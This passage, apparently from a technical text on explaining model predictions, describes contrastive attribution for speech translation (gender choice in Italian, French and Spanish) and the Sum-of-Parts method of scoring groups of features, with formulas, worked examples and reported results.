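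Synthetic recordings could also provide training examples that separate words that never occur apart naturally. But if every example of "surfer" without "ocean" has a synthetic voice, the network can learn to ignore "surfer" only in that voice and still use the word in real recordings.

### Why one word and not another

Hiding part of a recording can make a word less likely for many reasons, and an ordinary attribution combines them all. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) adapted SPES to explain why a speech-to-text model produced one word instead of a particular alternative. They studied translation from English speech into languages with grammatical gender. In Italian, for example, the "curious" in "I am curious" is "curiosa" if the speaker is a woman and "curioso" if the speaker is a man. The English words don't reveal the speaker's gender, so a model has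 to use the voice or fall back on a default.

Let $p(t)$ and $p(f)$ be the probabilities of the word the model produced and the alternative, and $\tilde{p}(t)$ and $\tilde{p}(f)$ the probabilities after masking. The usual contrastive score for text models is a difference of two changes:

$$S_{\text{diff}} = \big(p(t) - \tilde{p}(t)\big) - \big(p(f) - \tilde{p}(f)\big).$$

Conti and colleagues instead measure the change in the word's share of the two probabilities:

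$$S_{\text{rel}} = s - \tilde{s}, \qquad s = \frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)},$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the same share after masking.

An invented example shows why this matters.

| Hidden part | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.010 | | |
| The word "curious" | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| A cue to the speaker's gender | 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

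Hiding "curious" makes both forms ten times less likely, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The difference score still ranks "curious" first, because "curiosa" started out much more likely and so lost more probability. The relative score ranks the gender cue first.

Models produce words in pieces, so a model that has produced "professore", Italian for a male professor, may be partway through "professoressa", a female professor. Conti and colleagues therefore count the probability of "professore" only if the next piece starts a new word or is a punctuation mark.

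On translations into French, heatmaps from the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive heatmaps, while those from the relative score had a correlation of 0.33. The researchers then hid the highest-scoring parts of the sound and checked whether the model still produced either the masculine or the feminine form of the word. It did so in fewer than 20% of cases after they hid the top 2% of the sound by the difference score, but in more than 30% after they hid the top 20% by the relative score. When they hid the top 5% by the relative score, over 70% of the feminine words that still appeared in either form became masculine. Masculine words became feminine in at most about 30% of cases.

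Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, used the relative score to study how models choose the gender of words in Spanish, French and Italian. Hiding between 1% and 20% of the highest-scoring features reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and language. In the more accurate of the two kinds of model they tested, this reversed the gender of 52% to 67% of feminine words but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. Without information from the recording, this model strongly preferred masculine forms. If masculine is the default, the recording may contain no specific evidence for a masculine word that hiding features could remove.

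For the reversed cases in this model, the highest-scoring English word was "I" in 36% to 46% of examples. The model apparently gets the speaker's gender from the sound of "I" and uses it to translate a word elsewhere in the sentence. An attribution to "I" may therefore correctly explain the choice of "curiosa", even though "curiosa" translates "curious". Words such as "was" and "and" also scored highly, but they were often next to "I", and the researchers suspect errors in the automatic word boundaries.

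The reversals are good evidence that the hidden features matter, but they leave more than half of the cases unexplained. The analysis covered mainly the reversed cases, so "I" may be less important in the others. Knowing how much of the effect depends on choosing the right features would also require the reversal rate for random ones. Each explanation uses 20,000 masked copies of the recording, far too many for routine use.

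For the keyword network, one could ask why a recording scores higher for "ocean" than for "beach". Suppose that hiding "surfer" lowers the probability of "ocean" from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of "beach" from 0.4 to 0.2. "Ocean" still has two thirds of their combined probability, so "surfer" gets a relative score of zero. This correctly answers the contrastive question but would mislead someone who wants to know why the network detected "ocean" at all. The result also depends on the alternative chosen, which must be one of the network's outputs. If the network has learned to use "surfer" for "ocean" but not for "beach", the contrastive score will highlight "surfer" and still fail to locate the word "ocean".

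### One score for several words

If no information separates two co-occurring words, one can score them as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that predict by summing contributions from parts of the input, so the attribution is built into the prediction. It proves that such networks must make errors on certain tasks if every part is a single feature.

Let $f^*(S)$ be the correct output when only the features in $S$ are present, and $\alpha_i$ the contribution of group $G_i$. The insertion error for $S$ is

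$$\left| f^*(S) - f^*(\varnothing) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \right|.$$

Take a task in which the output should be 1 if both "ocean" and "surfer" are present and 0 otherwise. With separate contributions $a$ and $b$, the errors for "ocean" alone, "surfer" alone and both words add up to

$$|a| + |b| + |1 - a - b| \ge 1.$$

No choice of $a$ and $b$ can do better. But a single group containing both words, with a contribution of 1, has no error. If either word is enough, three groups are needed: "ocean" with a contribution of 1, "surfer" with 1, and both together with −1. The groups therefore distinguish a model that needs both words from one that needs either, even though the two models have the same Shapley values.

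The theorem generalises this example. If the correct output is a sum of $m$ products of features, at most $m$ groups are enough for zero error. For attributions to single features, You and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total error for certain sums of two products, and calculate that this bound grows exponentially with the number of features. Part of this growth comes from summing the errors over all possible sets of features, whose number doubles with each new feature.

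The theorem concerns features that interact, although it is described as being about correlated features. If two words occur together in every recording but their effects simply add up, a single score for each word is exact. A joint score can be needed when the network responds only to the combination, even if the words rarely occur together.

Their method, also called Sum-of-Parts, adds two trained components to an existing model. One selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the input. The original model makes a prediction from each group separately, and the other component chooses weights for adding these predictions together:

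$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x),$$

where $g_i$ is the mask for group $i$, $h$ the original model and $c_i$ the weight. Most weights are zero, so a person has only a few groups to look at. The components learn from the ordinary labels, and nobody has to specify the groups.

On photographs from ImageNet, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 30.6% for the best alternative, which used the top 20% of features according to SHAP. The comparison favours Sum-of-Parts because it could combine several groups of features, while the methods based on SHAP and similar scores had only one. Its groups also overlapped better with the marked objects, scoring 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the next best method. On questions about written passages, it had no clear advantage. Its error rate of 36.6% matched that of the best alternative, and its overlap with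 the marked evidence was 0.18, like that of two other methods.

Building in the attributions made the models less accurate. The image model made almost three times as many mistakes as the original, which had an error rate of 9.7%. On the written passages, the error rate rose from 31.8% to 36.6%. The method also needs 20 runs of the original model per input, although five groups worked about as well as 20 on ImageNet.

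Sum-of-Parts shows exactly how much each group added to a prediction, but the prediction comes from a new model. The original model used the whole input at once and may have relied on other evidence. The attribution also doesn't explain the role of individual features within a group, because the original model still processes them in ways that the weights don't explain. A joint score for "ocean" and "surfer" avoids an arbitrary choice between them, as a tie does when one averages over models. For the same reason, a linguist can't use a joint score to determine which of the two sounds is the word.
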